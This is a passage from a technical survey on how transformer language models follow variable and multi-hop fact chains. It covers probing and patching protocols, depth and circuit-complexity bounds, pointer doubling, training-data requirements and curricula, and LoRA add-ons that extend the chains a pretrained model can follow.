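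Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at each line break, and the best layer got only 31% of the assigned variables right. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last, so it can't affect which lines the model tracks. A simpler explanation is that the probes read the wrong vectors. If each value stays on its own line, no single vector holds all of them.

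### A copied digit that a probe misses

Whether a vector holds a copied number or a computed result matters in arithmetic chains but not in copy chains, where the unstated value is always a copy of a number in the prompt. Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that probes on arithmetic chains can mislead both when they fail and when they succeed.

The test prompts were school-level word problems, each ending with "Answer:". Merin made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number, then examined the vector at the last token. Since nothing else changed, any difference between the ten vectors came from that digit. A probe that first subtracted the average of the ten vectors read the digit correctly 85% of the time on average in Qwen2.5-7B and at least 92% in the looped transformer Ouro-1.4B, where chance is 10%. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a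 time, was correct 12% to 27% of the time across the four models tested. Even after more than 45,000 training questions, its best result was 52%.

The digit changes the vector only slightly, while differences between questions move it much further along the same directions. Subtracting the average removes that variation. Probing is easier when all prompts look alike. In simple addition questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read both numbers at least 96% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that a value is absent when the text is varied than when the prompts are synthetic programs.

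A successful probe is ambiguous because the last token carries information about so much of the prompt. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches, and the number and color of the benches were both readable at the last token. If the inputs to a sum are also readable there, a probe can appear to find the sum even if the model hasn't computed it.

### Testing for a computed value

Merin's protocol first tests whether a vector holds more than copies of the input digits. The same kind of probe, trained only on a list of those digits, gives a *copy ceiling*, the accuracy that copies alone would allow. The labels are remainders, for example after division by 5, because the scoring trick above no longer works perfectly when sums wrap around. If the probe trained on the vector scores above the ceiling, the network has combined the digits somehow.

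That combination might be a generic mixture, from which a probe could read *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* equally well. The next test therefore uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation. After removing the copies from the vectors, Merin measures how much of the remaining variation each candidate explains. Let *D*<sub>+</sub> be the share for *a* + *b* minus the share for *a* − *b* in problems that need the sum, and let *D*<sub>−</sub> be the reverse in problems that need the difference. Then

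$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-)$$

A vector that always favors differences lowers *D*<sub>+</sub> and raises *D*<sub>−</sub> by the same amount, so the preference cancels out. To pass, *I* must be at least 0.30 times the average share that the needed result explains, and both *D*s must be positive. Merin set this threshold using 420 sets of artificial vectors that contained copies and mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio among those sets was 0.19, and none of 420 new sets passed.

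An earlier version compared probe accuracies and failed at the point just before the model wrote the result. Probes could read random functions of the two digits there with at least 99% accuracy, so their accuracy on the real operation could not be clearly higher.

The last test, the *clamp*, checks whether the model uses the candidate value. It replaces the part of the vector that encodes the value with the same part from another problem, after removing the directions that encode the copied inputs. Merin compares the effect with that of replacing a random subspace and that of replacing the whole vector. In one experiment, clamping a sub-answer's directions changed what the model wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after the copied digit was removed.

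Removing copies of a value too aggressively can hide the fact that the model uses it. Merin trained five small transformers to compute a number, use it eight tokens later and never write it. The main form of the clamp detected the number in all five, but a form that removed copies more aggressively, leaving 26% to 44% of the value's directions, detected it in three.

The operation swap has the opposite weakness. In the same small models it passed wherever the value was present, including positions where the value had no effect on the answer.

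Some cases remain unsettled after all the tests. Merin looked for the unwritten value *a* + *b* in Ouro-1.4B, using problems whose answer is *a* + *b* − *c*. The signal passed the operation-swap test just before the model wrote the last digit, but it accounted for under 1% of the remaining variation. Clamping it changed the digit in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace. Because *a* + *b* also equals the answer plus *c*, the model may have found the answer some other way.

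### The country that is readable but unused

The protocol gave a clear result on a chain of stored facts. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete a sentence about the capital of a given city's country, with the country as the bridge entity. The test covered only cities for which the model got both hops right (1,038 cities in 25 countries), so it can't explain why models fail at other two-hop questions.

Clamping the country's directions to those of another country at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole vector did so in 85%. Replacing only the part that came from the name itself never produced the other country's capital, and swapping cities within the same country did not change the answer.

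At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onward. But the clamp had no effect there, and replacing the whole vector at layers up to 20 changed the answer in at most a few percent of cases. By layer 24 the replacement changed the answer every time, since the model had looked up the capital by then. Someone who probed only the last token would have wrongly concluded that the model holds the country there for the second lookup, when it had already used the country at the city's name.

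### Are sub-answers ready before the model writes them?

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) argues that models compute sub-answers only while they write a chain of thought. One of its test problems is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. After three worked examples, the models repeat the equations, then write B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6.

The team trained a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. Before the chain of thought, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. Once the chain had begun, accuracy reached 100% for both. The other eight models showed the same pattern, with no probe exceeding 68% for B or 26% for A before the chain. Patching supported the probe results. Replacing vectors in the written chain changed the final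 answer, while replacing those in the prompt had little effect.

A value can miss the 90% threshold and still be present in the model, though. Merin repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and found that a standard probe at the last prompt token read one of the digits copied from B's equation only 59% of the time, while comparing near-identical prompts recovered it 100% of the time. The threshold is also a poor guide when Kudo and colleagues have the model answer directly. The model is then right 77.8% of the time, so a probe trained on the correct answers can hardly do much better.

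Patching is also limited because the written chain restates B = 2 + 3. The model can compute B from that copy, so a patch in the prompt would have little effect whether or not the model had already computed B. Merin tried a shorter format that doesn't restate the equation. Replacing the whole vector at the end of B's equation changed the B that the model wrote in 96% of pairs, but so did replacing only the copied digit's directions. The operation swap was inconclusive. The protocol could not determine whether the model has computed B before it writes a chain.

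Direct answers gave a clearer result. Merin compared problems that share an answer but reach it through different sub-answers, such as these:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 | a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1 |
| Sub-answer b | 5 | 4 |
| Answer a | 6 | 6 |

If the model carries b forward as a separate value, copying it from problem 2 into problem 1 should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Merin replaced the whole vector at all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer, after every layer. The predicted answer appeared in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vectors at the digit that differed in b's equation produced that answer in about 90% of pairs. So the model doesn't carry b as a separate value beyond its equation, which is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' claim.

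Merin also tested pairs whose answers differed, because pairs with the same answer can't show whether the model carries the finished answer forward. The same replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. This is below the 10% Merin had required in advance but too much to dismiss, so the model may begin to form some answers slightly early.

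In these problems, Qwen2.5-7B reads the digits of b's equation from their own tokens until about layer 23 of 28, and the answer forms only then. One explanation is that the model has memorized the answer for each combination of three small digits and so would not need a sub-answer. This part of the evidence comes from one model and one kind of problem.

### What counts as evidence

Showing that a position holds an intermediate value requires a probe that does better than one trained on the inputs alone. Showing that the model uses the value requires a patch that changes the answer to one that would follow from the patched value but not from copies of the inputs. The patching test is easier in copy chains, where the value is itself a copy of an input, so patching the whole vector at a line without a number is enough.

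A negative result is informative only with a positive control. For a patch that has no effect, the control is showing that the same kind of patch works on a value of similar strength elsewhere. For a failed probe, it is showing that the same probe can read a value known to be present. When a partial patch has an effect, the natural comparison is the effect of replacing the whole vector.

The experiment in which Cheng and colleagues patched the result of one lookup into the next meets this standard, as does the one on countries in Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues' failed probes for the contents of boxes don't meet it on their own, since the vectors might hold the contents in a form that those probes miss. A high score on direct answers is even weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 76% of Merin's first set of direct-answer problems correctly, but the later tests found no sign that it had carried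 the sub-answer forward on the problems it got right.

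## How many layers and how much data a chain costs

A transformer can fail on a four-hop chain because it has too few layers, or layers too narrow, to carry out the computation with any weights. It can also fail because training doesn't find weights that would work. The test score looks the same either way, but more training data can help only in the second case.

### A lower bound on depth

Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on depth for questions about stored facts, of the form "Who is the r<sub>k</sub> of the … r<sub>1</sub> of e?". Consider a transformer with *L* layers, *H* attention heads per layer, and residual vectors of *d* numbers at *p* bits each. For some sets of relations, it can answer every *k*-hop question only if

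$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The theorem assumes that the attention weights can depend on the relations in the question but not on the starting entity *e*, and that there are at least two more entities than hops.

The proof works by counting bits. The network's computation at the relation words is the same for every *e*, so only the last four tokens, "e? Answer:", can combine *e* with the relations. Information about the relations reaches these tokens only through attention, and each head in each layer brings one vector to each token. The attention weights don't depend on *e*, so neither do these vectors, which together hold 4*LpdH* bits. The network has to answer correctly for any *e* using only those bits, so they must describe the entire function from starting entities to answers.

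To show that this description can be long, Yao and colleagues construct two relations. One entity is a sink that maps to itself, and the rest form a ring. Relation *f* moves each entity one place around the ring. Relation *g* sends whichever entity is at one particular place into the sink and leaves the others where they are. Suppose we apply *f* and *g* a total of *k* times, in any order that never uses *g* twice in a row. Each *g* then sends a different entity into the sink, so we can work out when each *g* was applied from the entities that end up there. Every order therefore gives a different function. There are more than 1.5<sup>k</sup> such orders, so telling them apart takes more than *k*/2 bits. Setting 4*LpdH* ≥ *k*/2 gives the bound.

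The bound is very weak at realistic sizes. Yao and colleagues trained networks of the size of GPT-2 small, with *d* = 768 and *H* = 12. At 16 bits per number, 8*pdH* is 1,179,648, so the theorem rules out a single layer only for chains of more than about 1.18 million hops, and 12 layers only beyond about 14 million. For 500 entities, the longest chain the theorem covers has 498 hops, and the bound for it is about 0.0004 layers. The bound is weak partly because the proof allows every head to deliver *d* numbers, while a head in GPT-2 copies only 64. Correcting for this lowers the one-layer threshold to about 98,000 hops. The theorem describes how depth must grow in the limit, and it can't explain why a model fails at three hops.

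The assumption about attention is reasonable for stored facts. The relation words are in the same places whatever the entity is, and the facts come from the weights, so Yao and colleagues see no obvious way for entity-dependent attention to help. They leave open whether the bound holds without the assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to copy chains, which violate the assumption because a network asked for w has to attend to the line that defines w. Yao and colleagues also discuss an earlier depth bound that needs no assumption about attention, but it is for a harder task in which each function takes a second argument from the prompt.

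They also measured the effect of depth directly, in a smaller world of 250 entities and 10 relations where chance is 2%. Each network received enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The depth needed rises with the number of hops even at a scale where the theorem sets no limit. But these scores don't distinguish between the two reasons for failure. A three-layer network that scores 38% on four hops may be unable to represent the solution, or it may need more data or a different training recipe to find it.

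### Treating the network as a circuit

A different argument for growing depth comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with input length, and a gate may take any number of inputs and output whether most are 1. In NC¹, a gate takes only a few inputs, but the depth may grow logarithmically with input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but most researchers believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey results that place transformers in TC⁰ when they have a fixed number of layers, work at limited precision and answer directly.

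Yao and colleagues connect this to chains with an example that needs only five entities. Each relation is one of the 60 rearrangements of the five that an even number of swaps can produce. Together, these rearrangements form the group A₅. Following *k* such relations is NC¹-hard, so a TC⁰ method for it would put all of NC¹ into TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length, even though the answer is always one of five entities.

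This difficulty comes from combining many rearrangements whose order matters, not from the number of bits that the theorem counts. However long the chain, its combined effect is one of 60 rearrangements, which takes less than six bits to record.

The argument assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is unproved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which relies on the same assumption, calls it widely believed but open. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no explicit lower bound is known for threshold circuits once the depth exceeds a small constant. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof about a related question, the size of circuits that add and multiply to compute certain polynomials. But Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this doesn't give the corresponding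 result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), from the same month, still lists the separation of TC⁰ from logarithmic space as unproved. Because NC¹ lies between those two, a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have settled that question too.

Even with a proof, the argument would show only that depth must grow with chain length, not how fast. For many chains, very slow growth is enough.

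### Doubling the jump

The networks described so far follow one link per layer. In *pointer doubling*, all lines of the program update at the same time, and each line copies whatever the line it refers to already holds. The table shows what each line's position holds for the eight-line program a = 5, b = a, c = b and so on up to h = g, assuming that an earlier layer has copied the name on the left of each line to the right-hand side.

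| Line | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b = a | a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| c = b | b | a | 5 | 5 |
| d = c | c | b | 5 | 5 |
| e = d | d | c | a | 5 |
| f = e | e | d | b | 5 |
| g = f | f | e | c | 5 |
| h = g | g | f | d | 5 |

In the first lookup layer, h's line looks up g and finds f. In the second, it looks up f, whose line has meanwhile moved on to d. In the third, it looks up d, whose line already holds the 5. The distance h's line reaches along the chain doubles with each lookup, from one link to two, four and then eight. A question about h needs one more layer to fetch the result, so the eight-hop chain takes five layers, counting the one that carries the names.

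*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a transformer with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers can follow *k* hops in a closely related task. The input is a string such as "b d a b a". One hop goes from a letter to its previous occurrence and then to the letter after that, so the final a leads to the second b. The next hop leads from that b to d. By this formula, a 12-layer network could follow up to 2,047 hops.

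They also argue that fewer layers are not enough. They prove that a group of computers with little memory, exchanging messages in rounds, can reproduce a transformer's *L* layers in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. Computer scientists conjecture that such a group needs about log *N* rounds to tell a single ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2. If the conjecture is true, transformers whose width grows much more slowly than the prompt need a depth proportional to log *k* for this task. The transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task showed the same threshold and learned a mechanism similar to the one in the proof.

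Doubling works when each link has its own position in the prompt, where the network can search before it needs the result, and when the network can represent several links as compactly as one. Copy chains meet both conditions if the program defines every name before using it. The line-by-line method also requires this order.

Some arithmetic chains qualify too. If b = a + 3 and c = 2b, then c = 2a + 6, and any number of such steps modulo 23 reduces to one multiplier, one added number and one variable name. The model can store these three items in a line's vector and combine them with those of the referenced line. This stops working when lines combine two variables, as in the problems of Altabaa and colleagues. The summary of x23 = x7 + x42 contains two names, the next round may produce four, and the vector soon runs out of room.

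When the facts are stored in the model's weights, a prompt such as "Who is the r₂ of the r₁ of e?" has no line for each person where the model could look up the next step in advance. The model could in principle combine the relation words before *e* appears. But if the facts are random, the only way to describe "r₂ of r₁" is to list its answer for every entity. For 100 entities this takes about 660 bits, which would fit in a vector of GPT-2's size. Combining two such lists is harder. Done directly, it needs a unit for every combination of starting entity, intermediate entity and answer, which makes a million units, while a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072.

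When the order of the relations doesn't matter, a chain may not need doubling. Suppose five people sit in a circle and each relation means "the person some number of seats to the left". Then following *k* hops means adding *k* numbers and taking the remainder after division by 5. One attention layer can collect all the numbers at once.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) extends this to a larger family of chains. It treats a chain as a machine with a fixed set of states *Q*, in which each input symbol moves the machine from state to state, just as a relation leads from entity to entity. Some machines, called solvable, break down into simple memory units and counters like the one above. For these, a transformer of depth O(|*Q*|² log |*Q*|) can handle inputs of any length. The smallest group that doesn't break down this way is A₅. The shortcut is practical only for machines with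 few states, because the formula gives tens of thousands of layers for 100 states and the width grows exponentially with the number of states.

Twelve layers are enough for three or four hops even at one hop per layer, so none of these results explains a failure at that length, and the cause must be in the training.

### How many questions a network needs to see

Yao and colleagues measured how much training data a network needs to learn multi-hop questions about 500 invented people and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". They divided the people into five groups of 100. Each relation links a person to someone chosen at random from the next group up, and every question starts in the bottom group. The network trained on the individual facts and a sample of the multi-hop questions, and was tested on other multi-hop questions. They counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy, where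 chance is 1%.

With 100 starting people and 20 choices of relation at each hop, there are 100 × 20<sup>k</sup> possible questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that sufficed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The share of questions needed for training halves with each hop, but the number needed rises tenfold. With too few, the network gets almost every question wrong. It scored 6.3% after training on a million four-hop questions and 100% after training on two million.

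These figures are coarse because the team tried only 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 times the two-hop number of questions. Three hops therefore need between 100,000 and 200,000 questions, and four hops need between one and two million, so the fourth hop multiplies the number needed by 5 to 20. Two hops may need fewer than 20,000 questions, the smallest number the team tried. In the smaller world with 10 relations, three hops took 20,000 questions and four took 80,000.

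In the smaller world, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which has about 770 million parameters, needed as many training questions as GPT-2 small. In the larger world, a GPT-2 small pretrained on ordinary text still needed the same 200,000 and two million questions. Yao and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once.

A four-hop question combines more facts than a two-hop question and comes from a much larger set of possible combinations. To separate these two effects, the team restricted how many relations could appear in the first two hops. With only one possible relation in each of those hops, the baseline of 20,000 training questions was enough to learn four hops. The number of questions needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the growing number of combinations is the main reason longer chains need more data.

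The network may not have carried out four lookups in a row in this experiment. With the first two relations fixed, there are again only 40,000 possible questions, and the person two hops away from any starting person is always the same. The network could learn that person directly as one more fact about each of the 100 starting people, then do the remaining two hops. If it did, the experiment shows that a question with two variable hops is as hard as a two-hop question, and we learn little about how hard four lookups in a row are.

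### One hop after another, learned all at once

Once training succeeds, the network carries out the hops in order. Yao and colleagues probed the model that had learned from two million four-hop questions and found all the bridge entities at the last token of the prompt, while probe accuracy was low at every other position. They then took pairs of questions that differ in only one bridge entity, patched the last token's vector from one question into the other at each layer, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell.

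The first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1 and hardly at all in higher layers. The second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in deeper layers. Patching the other tokens after the person's name had no significant effect. The hops therefore happen one after another at a single position, which rules out doubling and explains why each extra hop required more layers in the experiments with shallow networks.

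The network learned these steps at about the same time rather than one after another. Yao and colleagues repeated the patching on copies of the model saved every 1,000 training steps, and the parts that handle the first, second and third bridge entities all appeared around step 17,000 of 40,000. The first hop is the easiest, but a network that can find the first bridge entity and can't use it answers no better than before, so training doesn't reinforce that part.

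### Learning from the answer alone

*Sparse parity* is a task in which partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. The input is a row of *n* bits, *k* of which are in secret positions that stay the same throughout training. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the secret bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0.

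Suppose a network has learned that positions 1 and 2 matter but hasn't found position 4. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it flips the answer, so the network's best guess is right half the time, the same as if it had found nothing. No single bit, and no group of bits that leaves out a secret one, gives any information about the answer. Gradient training adjusts weights in whichever direction lowers the error a little, and here no such direction exists until all the parts are in place. Training is therefore close to a search through all the possible sets of positions. With 30 bits there are 435 sets of two, 4,060 sets of three and 27,405 sets of four.

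Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent the solution to this puzzle. They also consider a network of limited size, trained with a fixed number of passes over its data. They prove that it needs a number of examples exponential in *k* to learn to do better than guessing, because it can't store enough information about the examples in its weights to work out which positions are secret.

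When training also includes the intermediate values, about *n* examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, the training sequence then contains the running results 0 and 1 before the final 0. The first result is the bit at position 1, the second combines it with the bit at position 2, and the third adds the bit at position 4. Each token depends on the previous token and a single input bit. That bit is correlated with the token the network has to predict, which was not true of any bit in the original puzzle.

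Wen and colleagues trace how learning proceeds from there. Attention starts spread evenly over the input. The feed-forward part first learns the correlation with the right bit, which leads attention to shift toward that bit's position until nearly all its weight is there. Finally, the feed-forward part learns how to combine the two values.

The experiments used GPT-2-style networks with one to four layers and one to four heads, which received new examples at every training step. For 30 bits and up to four secret positions, the number of examples needed without written steps grew exponentially with *k*, the number of secret positions, but far more slowly when the networks were trained with written steps. For 100 bits, a network with one layer and one head couldn't learn even four secret positions from 10 million examples without written steps. With them, it learned every case tested, from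 20 secret positions to all 100.

Repeating the same examples many times helps a network that has to learn from answers alone. For 20 bits with six secret positions, almost all the networks solved the puzzle after 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. With written steps, five passes were enough. The error of a network without steps stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly to zero. During the flat stretch its attention was already concentrating on fewer positions, so it was making progress before its error fell. A network of the same size given a million different examples failed to learn, and its attention stayed spread out.

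Chains show a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues' networks went from near-zero to near-perfect scores, and the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' program model also rose in jumps. Cheng and colleagues' two-stage models stayed at chance when trained only on the final answer. Training on intermediate values gave each lookup its own error to reduce.

Chains are easier to learn than parity in two respects. A program states which name to look up next, so the network doesn't have to find the relevant positions by trial and error. Partial knowledge can also help a little. In Yao and colleagues' dataset, a relation links each of 100 people to someone chosen at random in the next group, so it never reaches about 37 people in that group. A network that looks only at the last relation in the question can rule those people out. Such hints may explain why unsuccessful networks scored 2% to 6% where chance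 is 1%. But they don't teach the network to follow the chain, and using them leaves less error to learn from.

It is harder to establish whether text with real reasoning steps also makes learning easier. Wen and colleagues measured how concentrated attention is when Qwen2-7B reads school math problems. Attention was more concentrated when the text contained worked solutions than when the answer directly followed the question, and more concentrated still in a version of the model trained further on mathematics. This fits their account, but they didn't measure how many examples the model would need in each case. Their paper also cites a broader conjecture about which tasks transformers can begin to learn, based on globality, a measure related to how many input tokens a learner has to consider together.

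### Short chains first

If a network learns nothing from the first hop until it can use the result, one remedy is to train it on questions that end after one or two hops. *Curriculum learning* starts with easy problems and adds harder ones in stages. Yao and colleagues trained a network for 10,000 steps on two-hop questions, then 10,000 on two- and three-hop questions, and finally 20,000 on two-, three- and four-hop questions. The network trained only on four-hop questions also received 40,000 steps in total.

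With this curriculum, the network learned four hops from 100,000 four-hop questions, about 0.6% of all possible ones, instead of two million. For three hops it needed 40,000 instead of 200,000. Patching showed that the part of the network for the first bridge entity now formed in the first stage, the part for the second in the next stage, and the part for the third in the last.

The curriculum saves less data once we count the easier questions too. For four hops, the network trained on 32,000 two-hop, 100,000 three-hop and 100,000 four-hop questions, or 232,000 different questions in all. That is about a ninth of the original two million, while the four-hop questions alone are a twentieth. For three hops, the total was 72,000, a little over a third of the original 200,000.

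The order of the questions also mattered. When Yao and colleagues mixed the same easier questions in from the start, the network still needed two million four-hop questions and scored only 7% with a million. In the smaller world, mixing raised accuracy from 9% to 99.8% with 40,000 four-hop questions. Easier questions can therefore help without staging, at least when there are fewer relations to combine.

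*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies the task of applying *k* rearrangements of *N* items one after another. It proves a lower bound for learners that use only statistical averages over their data, a common idealization of gradient training. Given only final answers and a realistic amount of computation, such a learner needs a number of examples that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *k*. A curriculum that trains on chains of one, two, four and eight hops and so on reduces this to a polynomial in *N* and *k*. Each new layer learns to join two jumps that the layer below has already learned. This is pointer doubling spread out over training, and it needs a depth proportional to only log *k*.

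Yao and colleagues add one hop per stage, and their networks can't double, so the polynomial guarantee doesn't carry over to their setting. Even with a curriculum, the number of questions needed rose from 40,000 for three hops to 100,000 for four. Two points on a coarse scale are too few to tell polynomial growth from exponential.

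## Why pretrained models lose the thread after a few lines

Pretrained models lose track of a chain after a few lines, even when the prompt contains the whole program. Jin and colleagues measured how soon this happens in thirteen base models, which have had only their initial training on general text. The models have 16 to 64 layers, enough for chains this short. Each program mixed three chains, and the scores use the team's more lenient measure, on which guessing gets 33%. The table shows six of the thirteen models.

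| Model | Layers | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 98% | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 99% | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 100% | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 100% | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 41.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 3.6 |

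The thirteen models' reach ranges from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. If Qwen3-8B guesses whenever it loses the chain, its scores imply it follows about 75% of the three-line programs, 31% of the four-line ones and 12% of the five-line ones.

Performance improves slowly with model size. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family adds 2.2 lines, and doubling the number of layers in OLMo-3 adds nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reaches 4.0 lines, and its accuracy falls to 42% at six lines and 38% at eight.

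The weakness also appears in plain English. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens. Each prompt listed birth years for three people, then added three sentences that each matched one person's birth year to another's, for example Bob's to Ann's. To give Bob's birth year, the model had to follow a chain of two lines. Almost all the models stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 unrelated tokens. Llama-3.1-8B does much better on Jin and colleagues' two-line programs, but it was trained on about fifteen times as much text, and the prompts differ too.

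### What the model does before it stops

A program with two chains of three lines might look like this:

```
K = apple
M = pear
B = K
N = M
D = B
P = N
what is D?
```

Jin and colleagues traced the computation by changing one of the starting words, or making one line refer to the other chain, and then patching vectors from the original run into the altered one. In Qwen3-8B, "apple" stays on its own line until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one line or four, and then the model copies it to the question's position. Before that, the identity of the chain moves down the program, in effect "D traces back to K". In Wu and colleagues' small model, by contrast, the number itself moved from line to line.

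A line counts as resolved if a linear probe at its right-hand side can tell which of two chains it belongs to at least 75% of the time. The second line of a chain is trivial, since B = K contains K itself. Qwen3-8B resolves the third line by layer 9 and the fourth by layer 17, but never resolves the fifth. Jin and colleagues call this line-by-line process a *relay*. In all thirteen models, it stops at the third, fourth or fifth line.

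When Qwen3-8B answers a five-line program correctly, it also follows the last one or two references backward at the question's position, starting with the nearest. One step back from line five leads to line four, which the relay has already resolved.

The relay covers four lines and the question adds one or two steps, for a total of five or six lines, well above the reach of 3.1. The gap probably comes from how the team measured each part. A probe that is right 75% of the time on two chains may be identifying only half the lines and be right by chance on half the rest, and the five-line traces cover only programs that the model answered correctly.

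### Why more layers and more loops add little

The model reads references at the question's position only during a short stretch of layers. Jin and colleagues located this stretch by measuring how much a reference's own token still affected the answer at each layer. The effect fell from 90% to 10% over an average of 7.1 layers, and this width was nearly the same in 16-layer and 64-layer models. The stretch begins about 42% of the way through the model, so a deeper model starts reading later but has about as many layers to read in.

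In Qwen3-8B, blocking the question's attention to the references during this stretch lowered accuracy on two-line programs from 99% to 76%. Blocking the same attention in the layers between the end of the stretch and the copying of the answer lowered accuracy by only one point. Those later layers still compute, but they don't extend the chain. The width of the stretch in any single model can shift by up to four layers depending on the details of the test, so the average is more reliable than a comparison between two models.

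Looped transformers also reach only a few lines, even though repeating their layers should give the relay more time. Ouro-1.4B applies a block of 24 layers four times. Its reach is 0 lines after one loop, then 1.6, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.2 lines after two, three, four and five loops. Ouro-2.6B has twice as many layers in each loop and reaches 2.7 lines after five. Huginn, which repeats a four-layer block, reaches 1.4 to 1.6 lines whether it repeats the block 8, 16 or 32 times. Ouro-1.4B learned the answer format when it was first shown four solved programs, but its reach never exceeded 3.3 lines.

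### A small add-on that extends the chain

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to adapt a model without changing its weights. Researchers freeze the weights and train a small add-on made of two thin matrices. Jin and colleagues put theirs at the input of a single layer, where it changes the residual stream at each position:

$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BAh$$

In Qwen3-8B, *h* has 4,096 numbers. The matrix *A* reduces them to eight, and *B* expands the eight back to 4,096. Counting the single number *s*, which stays very close to 1, the add-on has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 trained parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. It handles each position separately, so only the frozen attention layers can move information from one line to another.

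The team trained the add-on at layer 14 (counting from zero) on 1,200 batches of sixteen programs, with two chains of up to 20 lines. The training rewarded only the final answer and penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of programs for which the model ranked the right word first in its whole vocabulary. In *level order*, as in the program above, the first line of every chain comes first, then the second line of every chain, and so on. In *interleaved order*, lines from different chains are mixed at random, but each name is still defined before it is used.

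| Program | Model | 4 lines | 8 lines | 16 lines | 24 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, level order | frozen | 57.5% | 44.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| | with LoRA | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Two chains, interleaved | frozen | 60% | 44% | 21.5% | 17% |
| | with LoRA | 99.5% | 95% | 82% | 76.5% |
| Three chains, level order | frozen | 48.5% | 15.5% | 8% | not tested |
| | with LoRA | 97% | 83.5% | 58% | not tested |

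The jump from 15.5% to 99% on 24-line chains overstates how much better the model follows references. Part of the gain comes from learning to answer with one of the program's two starting words, which scores 50% even without following the chain. The same add-on trained at layer 26 scored 54.5% on 24-line chains because it had learned what an answer looks like but chose between the two chains almost at random. The gain from following the chain is therefore closer to the rise from 50% to 99%.

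A second add-on, which trained on chains of up to 40 lines, gave Qwen3-8B a reach of 50 lines in a single pass.

### How the relay advances

With the layer-14 add-on, the relay of values from line to line no longer stops at line four. Jin and colleagues ran probes on sixteen-line chains and measured how far up its own chain each line attended.

| After layer | Lines resolved | Attention reaches |
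|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 lines up |
| 17 | 6 | 2 lines up |
| 18 | 6 | 2 lines up |
| 19 | 8 | 3 lines up |
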